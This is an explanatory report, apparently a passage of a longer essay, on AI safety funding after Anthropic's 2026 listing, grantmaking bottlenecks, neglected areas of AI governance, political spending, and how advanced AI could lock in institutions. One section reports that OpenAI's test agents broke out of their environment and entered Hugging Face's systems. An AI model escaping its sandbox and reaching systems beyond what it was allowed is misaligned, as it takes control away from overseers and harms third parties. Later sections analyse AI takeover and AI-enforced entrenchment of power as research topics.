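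Money is harder to compare, because a company's valuation or fundraising isn't annual spending. For a rough sense of scale, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026, in *Fortune*) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in its November 2026 stock market listing. If Anthropic spent that evenly over five years, it would come to about $16 billion a year, nearly nine times what all thirteen funders expected to give in 2026. This figure covers only one company and excludes its revenue and other funding. Part of the money will pay for Anthropic's own safety research, so the ratio compares building AI with independent work on its risks rather than with all safety work.

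### The money that may be coming

The same listing could eventually provide far more money than the funding table shows. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at that price, into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by a set amount. Employees have pledged around $23 billion in stock, which the company matches, giving three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff.

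Little of this money is available yet. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the listing, or until about May 2027, though the restriction could end earlier, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Anthropic has announced no timetable for payments from the Public Benefit Fund. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

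The founders' pledges are also the least certain part. Canelakes points out that Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that have no legal force, with timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. Their value depends on the share price, which swung by more than $30 in the first three days of trading.

No one knows what share of the charitable money expected from Anthropic's IPO will go to AI work. Two of the company's founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, discussed which charitable causes do the most good on a car journey when they were doctoral students, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. That interest could lead them to fund malaria nets as easily as AI policy. In the month it went public, Anthropic pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first payments went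 to recipients including a food bank and a homeless shelter. Coefficient, whose leaders take AI risk very seriously, still planned to send about half of its 2026 giving to GiveWell's recommended health charities.

Six months before the listing, Ransohoff (2026) made the best-known projection of the total in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. It adds $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for Anthropic's employees, for a total of $370 billion. If the holders give away 10% a year, that is $37 billion a year for all causes. With valuations twice as high and a payout of 15%, the annual figure is close to $100 billion.

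The 10% looks too high for the next few years. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that wealthy people have tended to give 1% or 1.5% a year, which would reduce $37 billion to roughly $4–6 billion. Early evidence supports this. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, about 0.5% of Ransohoff's estimate of its assets, and had paid out less than $200 million by late September. But foundations often start slowly, and people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have an unusual reason to give quickly.

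Chuzeville tried to narrow the projection to AI safety by assuming when the shares can be sold, how fast the owners give and which causes they choose. In the central scenario, annual funding jumps from $0.4 billion in 2027 to $6.8 billion in 2028 and then stays flat, but the field can use only $0.9 billion of it well in the first year. The field can't absorb the full annual amount until 2033, and by then about $20 billion has been delayed or diverted. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not a forecast. The $0.9 billion limit is below what funders expected to give in 2026 under Manifund's broader definition, so either much of the 2026 money lies outside "strict" safety, funders are spending it badly, or the field can grow faster than the model assumes.

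### Is the field short of money or of people who can use it?

Expected funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the number of workers probably grew by less than half. If that's right, the field has more money per worker than before, and useful work may go undone even when someone would pay for it. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages an AI grantmaking team at Coefficient, argued in May 2026 that the tightest constraint was the number of grantmakers. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent for another year.

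Reading applications takes grantmakers relatively little time per dollar, but Coefficient increasingly does what it calls active grantmaking. Its staff identify a gap, such as the need for better technology to verify international agreements, decide what kind of organisation could fill it, and find someone to start one. Muehlhauser described dozens of such gaps that had attracted no good applications.

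Scott Alexander, a writer who has served as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, found this hard to reconcile with his own observations. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and noted that SFF's temporary grantmakers direct millions of dollars after investigating for a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that some such groups were looking for donors other than Coefficient, some could spend more only on projects below Coefficient's standard, and some were waiting in its queue. The third reason supports Muehlhauser's case for hiring. The second depends on how high the standard should be, and another commenter asked why Coefficient didn't lower it instead of hiring.

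SFF's 2026 round gives some support to both of them. Twelve part-time recommenders endorsed $63 million in grants, more than twice the top of SFF's predicted range, so part-timers can direct a lot of money quickly. But the head of the company that runs the process said it had caused confusion and delays, and SFF later withdrew one recommendation after learning of the recipient's public statements.

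Abramovitch disputed the claim by comparing headcounts. The field has 1,400 people and about 50 full-time grantmakers, so each grantmaker has 28 people to fund, or about three organisations of average size, many of them asking for a renewal. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could do this work if funded. That is a fair point about active grantmaking, though nobody can count those people. Aaron Scher pointed out that the disagreement depends on whether active grantmaking works. If it does, extra grantmakers are very valuable, but Coefficient has published little evidence of how often it works.

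Applicants objected for more personal reasons. Coefficient extended its deadline that month because too few people had applied, but in June a rejected candidate posted an email saying that Coefficient had received more than 1,500 applications. Both can be true if few applicants met the standard. Muehlhauser said that hiring rounds often end with vacancies because managers' time is scarce too, and someone replied that Coefficient should hire more managers. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, thinks the shortage of senior people is the tighter constraint. Recent graduates have done well in these jobs, but they need someone to train them.

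Small projects can also be short of money. A 2026 funding round on grantmaking.ai attracted 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the $1 million available paid for 33, so at least 58 projects that reviewers liked got nothing from the round. The average grant was about $30,000. The shortage of people is probably worst for large new organisations, which need an experienced founder and a funder willing to work closely with them, while an individual with a good idea for six months' research may need only money. Someone able to start or run an organisation is therefore probably worth more to the field than one would guess from the funding totals.

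### When AI wealth pays for scrutiny of AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, who spent six days at its offices investigating. Redwood runs on philanthropy, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025.

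That grant came mostly from a Facebook fortune. The next wave of money will come from shares in the companies that these groups examine, which creates a conflict of interest. A research group that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's founders has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if no one asks it to. The funding will also depend on AI share prices. TNW argues that if they fall, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink just as the need for it grows. That doesn't follow for every fall, since shares might drop because AI turned out to be less powerful than investors hoped. But it's a serious worry if they drop after an accident, or because competition has pushed companies to cut corners.

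Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, argues that philanthropy has a role because government moves too slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also rejects the idea that Coefficient is becoming "the Anthropic Foundation". In October 2026 Coefficient announced that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. This policy covers Coefficient's own holdings but not those of the donors it advises. Astralis goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, which protects its independence but rules out much of the new wealth.

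## Which parts remain neglected now that AI is a major political issue?

AI became a major issue in American politics in 2026, so AI governance as a whole is harder to call neglected than it was. In late September, 64% of American adults told the polling organisation AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, and only 8% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that majorities in both parties said "too quickly", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already put the overall figure at 63% in February.

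Politicians were doing more about AI, though. In October, President Trump announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In the November midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, if the president will sign it.

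About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. That support helps a politician who proposes a rule, but someone still has to work out what a company must show before it releases a model, persuade a committee to adopt the requirement, and check that the company has met it.

Attention can also lead many people to do the same work. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can break into computer networks on its own, dozens of safety and governance organisations each tracked the news and prepared their own response. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes duplicated effort, missed opportunities and contradictory public messages. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups for about 130 organisations, to help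 the organisations respond together next time.

### Research and advocacy

In spring 2025, the United States had about 203 full-time-equivalent staff doing AI governance research and fewer than 60 doing advocacy, according to a count by the head of a small American advocacy group. The count, based on organisations' websites and LinkedIn, classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, classed government relations and communications staff as advocates, and split managers and support staff between the two. It left out government employees, most professors, and the group's own ten staff, who expected to lose their jobs because funders had turned the group down.

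The exact count was 202.5 researchers to 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 to 1. Many researchers also brief officials, but if each spends a tenth of their time on this and is half as effective as a professional advocate, the ratio is still almost 3 to 1. The compiler had an interest in the result and did not publish the underlying list, but would need to have missed nearly 150 advocates for the groups to be equal in size.

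The argument for moving people into advocacy is that research mostly helps by making advocates more effective. A surveyor's layout helps every builder on a crew, so a crew of 1,000 should hire a surveyor, but a crew of two would get more houses built by hiring a third builder. If policy research works like surveying, three researchers for every advocate is far too many.

The comparison is only partly right, because a surveyor has to visit each site, whereas any number of advocates can use the same paper, including people who start work years later. Some research also reaches decision-makers directly. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its researchers received a growing number of requests for advice from companies writing safety policies and governments writing public policies. But a good proposal is unlikely to become law if nobody takes it to a legislator, and fewer than 60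 people is very few for a country with Congress and 50 state legislatures.

The shortage also has a legal cause. Much of the field's money comes through private foundations, and US law bars them from funding election campaigns and severely restricts their funding of lobbying. Individual donors have more freedom. A foundation's absence from this work is therefore weak evidence of whether the work is useful.

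### Technical staff at regulators

Governments gave their testing bodies more to do in 2026. In June, Trump ordered federal agencies to evaluate the most capable models for hacking ability before release, using up to 30 days of early access from developers. In August, the EU's AI Office gained power to enforce rules on the most capable models. Thirty days may be enough to run a good existing test, but it leaves little time to develop a new one.

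Founders Pledge describes the AI Office and its American and British counterparts, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, as small teams that need outside experts to fulfil even their basic mandates. Before the August deadline, the AI Office was relying on nonprofits to work out how to measure whether a model manipulates people. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to one of these nonprofits, FAR.AI, and $200,000 to another, Apart Research, which was running a six-month task force on the problem.

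A funder has a reason to emphasise the gap that its grants fill. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, also calls expertise and staffing in government bodies "uncomfortably scarce", but GovAI has a similar interest because it trains people for such jobs. The shortage is probably worse at CAISI, whose budget is a fraction of the British institute's. Founders Pledge also warned that political support for the British institute was weakening, but the October funding increase suggests that the institute's budget, at least, is safe for now.

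Voters support checking whether people can control AI, but too few people do this work. Someone who can design reliable tests may be more useful in government than in another research group, though governments usually pay less than AI companies.

### Power, the moral status of AI, and space

Roughly 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but for many other AI risks "the number is in the tens", according to 80,000 Hours. It doesn't list those risks, but they probably include the use of AI to concentrate power, the moral status of AI systems (whether they have interests that people ought to respect) and the governance of space.

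Suppose 30 people work on one of these problems. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer does more good there than in a field of 1,000 unless the problem's importance times its tractability is more than 33 times lower than the larger field's. A speculative problem could fall that far short. For example, someone who thinks that current choices will have almost no effect on how people use space a century from now has no good reason to work on that problem just because few others do.

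The three fields also differ in how much help they get from people outside them. Competition lawyers, civil liberties groups and scholars of coups do work that could prevent a dangerous concentration of power, even if they never mention advanced AI. Philosophers of mind and animal welfare researchers contribute to the question of moral status. Space lawyers have spent decades on treaties, but probably few have considered what advanced AI would change. So the figure of "tens" probably understates the effort on concentration of power more than the effort in the other two fields.

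Rising public concern about AI won't necessarily bring people to these subjects. According to WilmerHale, candidates in the midterms campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters can see those harms. AI systems that might deserve moral consideration can't vote or sue, and neither can the future people who would live with the results of a bad division of resources in space. Small fields are also vulnerable to the choices of a single donor. By early 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, had stopped funding work on digital minds. It may have had good reasons, but in a field of a few dozen people, such a decision can determine whether a newcomer finds a job.

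### The regional gap

Most organisations in AI governance are in a few cities in North America and Europe. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined how African governments describe their own priorities, using 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026 and the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries. They rated each document's emphasis on development and safety separately. All thirteen countries scored high on development, but only Nigeria and Morocco scored high on safety, and six countries, including Egypt and Senegal, scored low on safety.

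When the documents did discuss risk, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs. They almost never dealt with concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight or the behaviour of much more capable systems. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Most African governments have no AI strategy at all, so the countries in the study are among the most active on the continent.

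These ratings measure what governments say in public, and a ministry with a cautious strategy may have nobody to carry it out. Iluobe and Selvan think tight budgets explain part of the pattern, since a government short of electricity and hospitals has other urgent uses for its officials' time. They add that some of the risks have already arrived, citing altered audio clips that inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election.

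The value of filling this gap depends on the decision in question. African officials have little say over when an American company releases a model, but much more over which foreign systems their own governments buy and what positions their countries take in international negotiations. Iluobe and Selvan also cite evidence that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, so local specialists could do work that a larger team in London would do badly.

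### Why opposing spending matters

A headcount of people who favour a policy leaves out the people trying to stop it. If 500 people want a rule, their prospects are very different with 50 opponents and with 50,000. A simple contest model shows the effect. Let R be the resources supporting a proposal and O the resources opposing it, and suppose that

chance of success = R / (R + O).

One more unit of support then raises the chance of success by about O / (R + O)². The table sets R at 500. The model and its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to AI policy.

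| Opposing resources (O) | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit of support |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 0.00017 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.00050 |
| 5,000 | 9% | 0.00017 |
| 50,000 | 1% | 0.00002 |

An extra unit does the most good when the two sides are evenly matched. When O rises from 5,000 to 50,000, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of more than eight, even though the number of supporters hasn't changed. A measure of neglectedness that counted only supporters would not show this drop.

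Returns also fall more slowly when opposition is heavy, so a badly outnumbered side can grow a great deal before extra people become much less useful. With O at 5,000, increasing support from 100 to 500 reduces the value of the next unit by only 14%, compared with 80% under logarithmic returns.

The size of the contest also matters. If five people support an obscure technical standard and five oppose it, one more supporter adds about 0.05, roughly 300 times as much as in the contest between 500 and 5,000. The larger contest would be the better choice only if it were at least 300 times as important. This is a reason to look for decisions that few people on either side have noticed.

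### Campaign and lobbying totals in 2026

Much of the political spending on AI in 2026 came from two rival networks of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

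*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had put more than $180 million into super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. Both totals combine money from supporters and opponents of regulation, so neither measures opposition alone.

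The money was concentrated in a few contests. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed election filings and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and was running for a House seat. A week before the general election, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

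Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Under the contest model, that would give him a 65% chance of winning if money were all that counted. He lost, but a candidate with those odds loses about one time in three. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's side did not gain an ally by defeating Bores. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Senate candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

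Transformer concluded that pro-safety campaign groups did well in the midterms and industry groups did poorly. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either camp lost, but Republicans did badly in general that year, which makes the effect of the groups' spending harder to judge.

Lobbying costs less than campaigning, but it continues after the election. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying, Microsoft $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled it. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

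For a rough comparison, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying by eleven technology companies and their trade associations between January and March, or $80 million a year at that rate. Assuming each of the 56 advocates counted in 2025 cost $200,000 a year, together they would cost about $11 million, or one-seventh as much. The gap on AI safety rules is probably smaller, because these companies also lobby on competition law, privacy and other issues, and Anthropic supports some of the rules that others oppose.

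### Are only the popular parts crowded?

The claim that AI governance is no longer neglected is most convincing for public commentary on new models, and fairly convincing for general policy research in the United States and Britain. It is much weaker for advocacy, for testing inside governments, and for the problems where 80,000 Hours counts only tens of people working. Human control of AI is one of the most popular goals in polls, yet regulators still lack the staff to check for it, so the rival claim that only the popular parts are crowded isn't quite right either.

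A crowded debate can also make specialists more valuable. Suppose someone can improve the testing clause in a bill. If the bill's chance of passing rises from 3% to 30% because voters have started to care, the work becomes ten times as valuable in expectation, as long as nobody else would have made the same improvement. The effect is strongest for skills that most newcomers to the debate lack, such as knowing how to verify a company's claim about its training data. It is weaker where party loyalty decides the outcome and legislators ignore expert advice.

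Newcomers may fill the gaps anyway. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship. According to one estimate from April 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety fellowships that year. If 2% of 2,000 graduates entered a field of 40 people, they would double its size.

That could happen quickly in research, if funders pay for the jobs. It will take longer where the work requires experience, since most fellows are junior. Government jobs may also require citizenship or a security clearance. The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Someone who can already draft a testing requirement or run a safety evaluation could influence its first AI bills, but a graduate who starts training that month will probably arrive after legislators have settled many of the details.

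## Why might decisions about advanced AI have unusually lasting effects?

Most political decisions stop mattering within a few generations. Some researchers think a few decisions about advanced AI would matter for much longer, because the technology could let people keep an institution or a set of values in place for thousands or even millions of years.

### The wash-out objection

The usual objection is that the effects of any decision wash out over time. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses "wash out" to mean that, after some date, the decision makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to how good the world is. This can happen quickly even with enormous events. Half a century after cities in Japan and Vietnam were bombed, researchers could detect no effect on population, poverty or consumption there, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work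 by the philosopher David Thorstad.

Forecasts also get less accurate as people look further ahead. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb, 2021) models an altruist choosing between a project that pays off soon and one that pays off in the distant future, using estimates that get noisier the later the payoff. If the noise grows quickly enough, the altruist should choose the nearer project even though more is at stake in the distant future.

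Schwitzgebel's *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* also argues that an action's risk of failure compounds over time. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of still making its intended difference after a century, and the same chance again in each later century. After 1,000 years, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. After a billion years, it is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. Even if the risk of failure were only 1% per million years, the chance of lasting a billion years would be 0.004%.

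Many people who accept the objection make an exception for human extinction, since nobody could reverse it. MacAskill doubts that extinction is so different. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks that another species would probably build a civilisation eventually, and that if none did, there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those estimates, extinction would leave the region empty only about a quarter of the time. An AI takeover probably wouldn't leave it empty either, because the AI systems would build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future is therefore judging that one lasting civilisation would be better than another.

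To answer the objection, MacAskill looks for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and predictably change how good the future is in expectation. He calls such effects "persistent path-dependence". The rule of driving on the right would fail the third condition even if drivers followed it for a million years, since driving on the left works about as well. In the same series, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that effects meeting all three conditions are likely.

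### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in as a drop in uncertainty about some feature of the long-term future, after which far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance. These chances are judged by an imaginary observer who knows much more than anyone does today. Suppose this observer gives each of ten possible world constitutions a 10% chance of prevailing. A treaty that then raises one of them to 91% and leaves the others at 1% each is a lock-in event, even if the winning constitution takes effect fifty years later.

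Lock-in can exist even when change is possible. A dictator might be able to free the country at any time but never want to. The philosopher Toby Ord's earlier definition, which asks whether key features of civilisation are "almost impossible to change", handles this case badly because the dictator has the power to change them. MacAskill prefers the newer definition and treats lock-in as a large amount of path dependence, with no sharp boundary. The newer definition's drawback, as Finnveden and colleagues admit, is that it covers both a ruler who rashly imposes a first guess about how people should live and a society that is unlikely to change its mind because it has already thought carefully.

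Human extinction is a lock-in event under this definition. Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned about global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a small subset of those that might have prevailed.

### How an institution could preserve its goals

Finnveden and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, which is a stricter standard than advanced AI. A government with such systems might want to keep its country democratic for as long as possible.

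A government that wants to preserve a goal over the long term must first specify that goal. A written constitution leaves gaps, and its founders won't always be there to fill them, just as nobody today can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. The government could instead train an AI system to act as a judge, have it discuss hard cases with the founders at length, and keep the trained system as the record of what they meant.

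The government then aligns other AI systems with the judge's interpretation and puts them in charge of everything its survival depends on, such as the army, the police and the power supply. Past rulers had to rely on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders or join a coup.

Keeping several copies of the judge protects it from damage. Suppose each stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing on any given day, and every night the government resets it to whatever most of the copies show. With three copies, the chance that most copies of a digit are wrong on a given night is about 3 in a million, and with five it is about 1 in 100 million. Real hardware is far more reliable. But the method works only if the errors are independent, so the government must also keep the copies in different places, because an earthquake could damage all the copies in one place.

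Working AI systems can still drift even if the original is stored perfectly. A system that runs a police force for fifty years has to learn new facts, and learning may change what it values. When a hard case comes up, the government can start several fresh copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agree. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The government can also limit drift by resetting working systems often and requiring less experienced copies to approve what more experienced ones do.

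The fresh copies may still disagree, or a new argument may persuade all of them to give up on democracy. A cautious government could then choose a safe compromise and keep its AI systems from encountering the argument. In the extreme, it could suppress philosophy or halt technological progress. Even muddled values could last this way, as long as nobody is allowed to examine them. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would go so far, and note that an institution that stopped developing technology too early might never be able to leave Earth.

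### What has to go right

This kind of lock-in requires people to align AI systems reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think a relatively easy version of alignment would be enough. The systems need only be human-level and have values close to the founders', and a government without rivals could run slow, expensive checks on them. If people build such systems without solving even this version, the founders' values won't last. In that case, Finnveden and colleagues think the world is more likely to end up ruled by misaligned AI systems than to keep its future open.

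The founders also need enough power that nobody can overthrow them. In the simplest case, one country, company or alliance dominates the world. MacAskill adds that rival states could reach a similar result by giving all their military and police AI systems the goal of enforcing a treaty. Each side would have to verify the other's systems, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally. Without a dominant power or such a treaty, a rival could conquer the institution or outgrow it.

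A dominant government would still have to watch for rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a separate AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. No country could have afforded that for its whole population. They cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At those rates, the annual cost per person would be between about $300 and $15,000 by 2032. They also think much less surveillance would be enough if it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space.

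Finally, the institution faces little threat from outside. Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster ends human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as today's would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An institution run by AI should do better, because it needs no crops and can survive years without sunlight. Aliens could be more powerful than the institution, but they probably won't arrive for billions of years.

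Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, and least sure that anyone can rule out every source of drift. They assess feasibility and mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to try. But they suggest that even unambitious leaders might try, because AI could make political change so fast that leaders would need much more stable institutions just to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they had built those, making them last even longer might take little extra effort.

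### Other ways for choices to last

Death has always limited how long a ruler can stay in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It is unclear how much difference longer lives alone would make. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, which suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons.

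Values can also outlast the people who hold them. People will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps one day those of their children, whose beliefs parents have never been able to control exactly. A regime that designed its citizens to support it would not need to spy on them. Even in a free society, each generation might pass on its moral views unchanged, including the mistaken ones.

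People may also become able to make lasting changes to their own minds. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, and social pressure could push ordinary people to do the same with views their community approves of. Some of the preferences people chose would be self-preserving, such as wanting to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that a country could use AI to make irrevocable commitments, such as to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if retaliating would hurt it too.

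The remaining mechanisms would remove past sources of disruption. New inventions have often changed who holds power, but that would stop if society eventually discovered nearly everything there is to discover. If one group held most of the world's power, competition between countries would no longer force change, and a dictator who never hears an objection has little reason to reconsider. Defence dominance, where holding territory is much easier than taking it, would end conquest. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, but MacAskill thinks the advantage could be permanent between star systems. He doesn't count this as lock-in by itself, since ideas could still spread even if borders never changed.

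Concentrated power is the easiest of these mechanisms to take seriously now because, unlike most of the others, it doesn't need technology that may be a long way off.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A group that starts with temporary control could extend it indefinitely. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extends their lives faster than they age.

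This is also a reply to Schwitzgebel's compounding argument, which assumes that the risk of failure stays the same in every period. The table starts with MacAskill's 10, 20 and 40 years and continues the doubling. Its figures for the risk of losing power are invented.

| Risk of losing power | Still in power after 10,000 years | After 1.3 million years | After 1.3 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
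| 10% every decade | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10% in each stage, with each stage twice as long as the last | 35% | 17% | 6% |
| 10% in the first stage, then half as much in each later stage | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If h(t) is the yearly risk of losing power at time t, the chance of still holding it at time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

A group has some chance of lasting forever only if the total risk over all future years is finite. In the second row, the yearly risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, slightly too slowly for the total to be finite, so the group eventually loses power. In the third row, the yearly risk falls faster, and most of the risk comes in the first few decades.

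The formula doesn't determine which row is realistic. Past rulers had strong reasons to reduce their risks but usually failed, so the third row is realistic only if technology improves rulers' protection faster than it creates new threats to them. If it does, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the tools for permanent control. MacAskill thinks it may be possible that the American founders have already passed that point, if the United States leads the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and then builds the founders' liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces.

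### How much could this century settle?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, with an expected value of 50. If events this century remove a third of the variance, a well-informed person in 2100 might put the expected value at about 79 or 21, depending on what had happened. Much would still be undecided, since a future with an expected value of 79 could turn out to be worth nothing.

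The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement. He doesn't derive it from a model or give a range, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. The estimate combines guesses about when AGI will arrive, whether explosive growth will follow, and whether people in power will try to entrench themselves. For the timing of AGI, the Forethought essay cites 2025 forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Someone who doubts any of the three guesses should expect less to be settled this century. Whether this period is more decisive than others is a separate question.

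### The record of failed attempts

Finnveden and colleagues think past failures to make a regime or religion permanent are weak evidence about the future, because advanced AI could weaken the four causes of most of those failures: invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and put up monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever", but after he died, the old religion returned and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments.

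MacAskill makes a similar point with a roulette wheel. The ball moves wildly while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in a single slot. The comparison shows only that past upheaval is compatible with later stability, not that society is slowing down. Advanced AI would probably speed up change before any slowdown. He expects this turbulent stage to last years or decades. If it lasts for centuries, early attempts at lock-in will have to survive far more upheaval than he assumes.

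Some attempts at entrenchment have succeeded, though destroying a set of beliefs has been easier than keeping one's own dominant. MacAskill describes Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect. The crusade killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But the Church couldn't prevent new rivals from emerging, and within two centuries the printing press was helping to spread Protestantism.

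Values can also outlast the institutions that produced them. *Position* (2026) cites historical research tracing present differences in values to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago, and argues that values and institutions help keep each other in place. This is evidence against the view that nothing lasts, but persistence over a few centuries is little evidence of persistence over a million years.

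### Drift and rivals

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson (2022) objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software never ages, but it still decays. Hanson concludes that lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable and take over the world. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI system rapidly outgrowing everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen.

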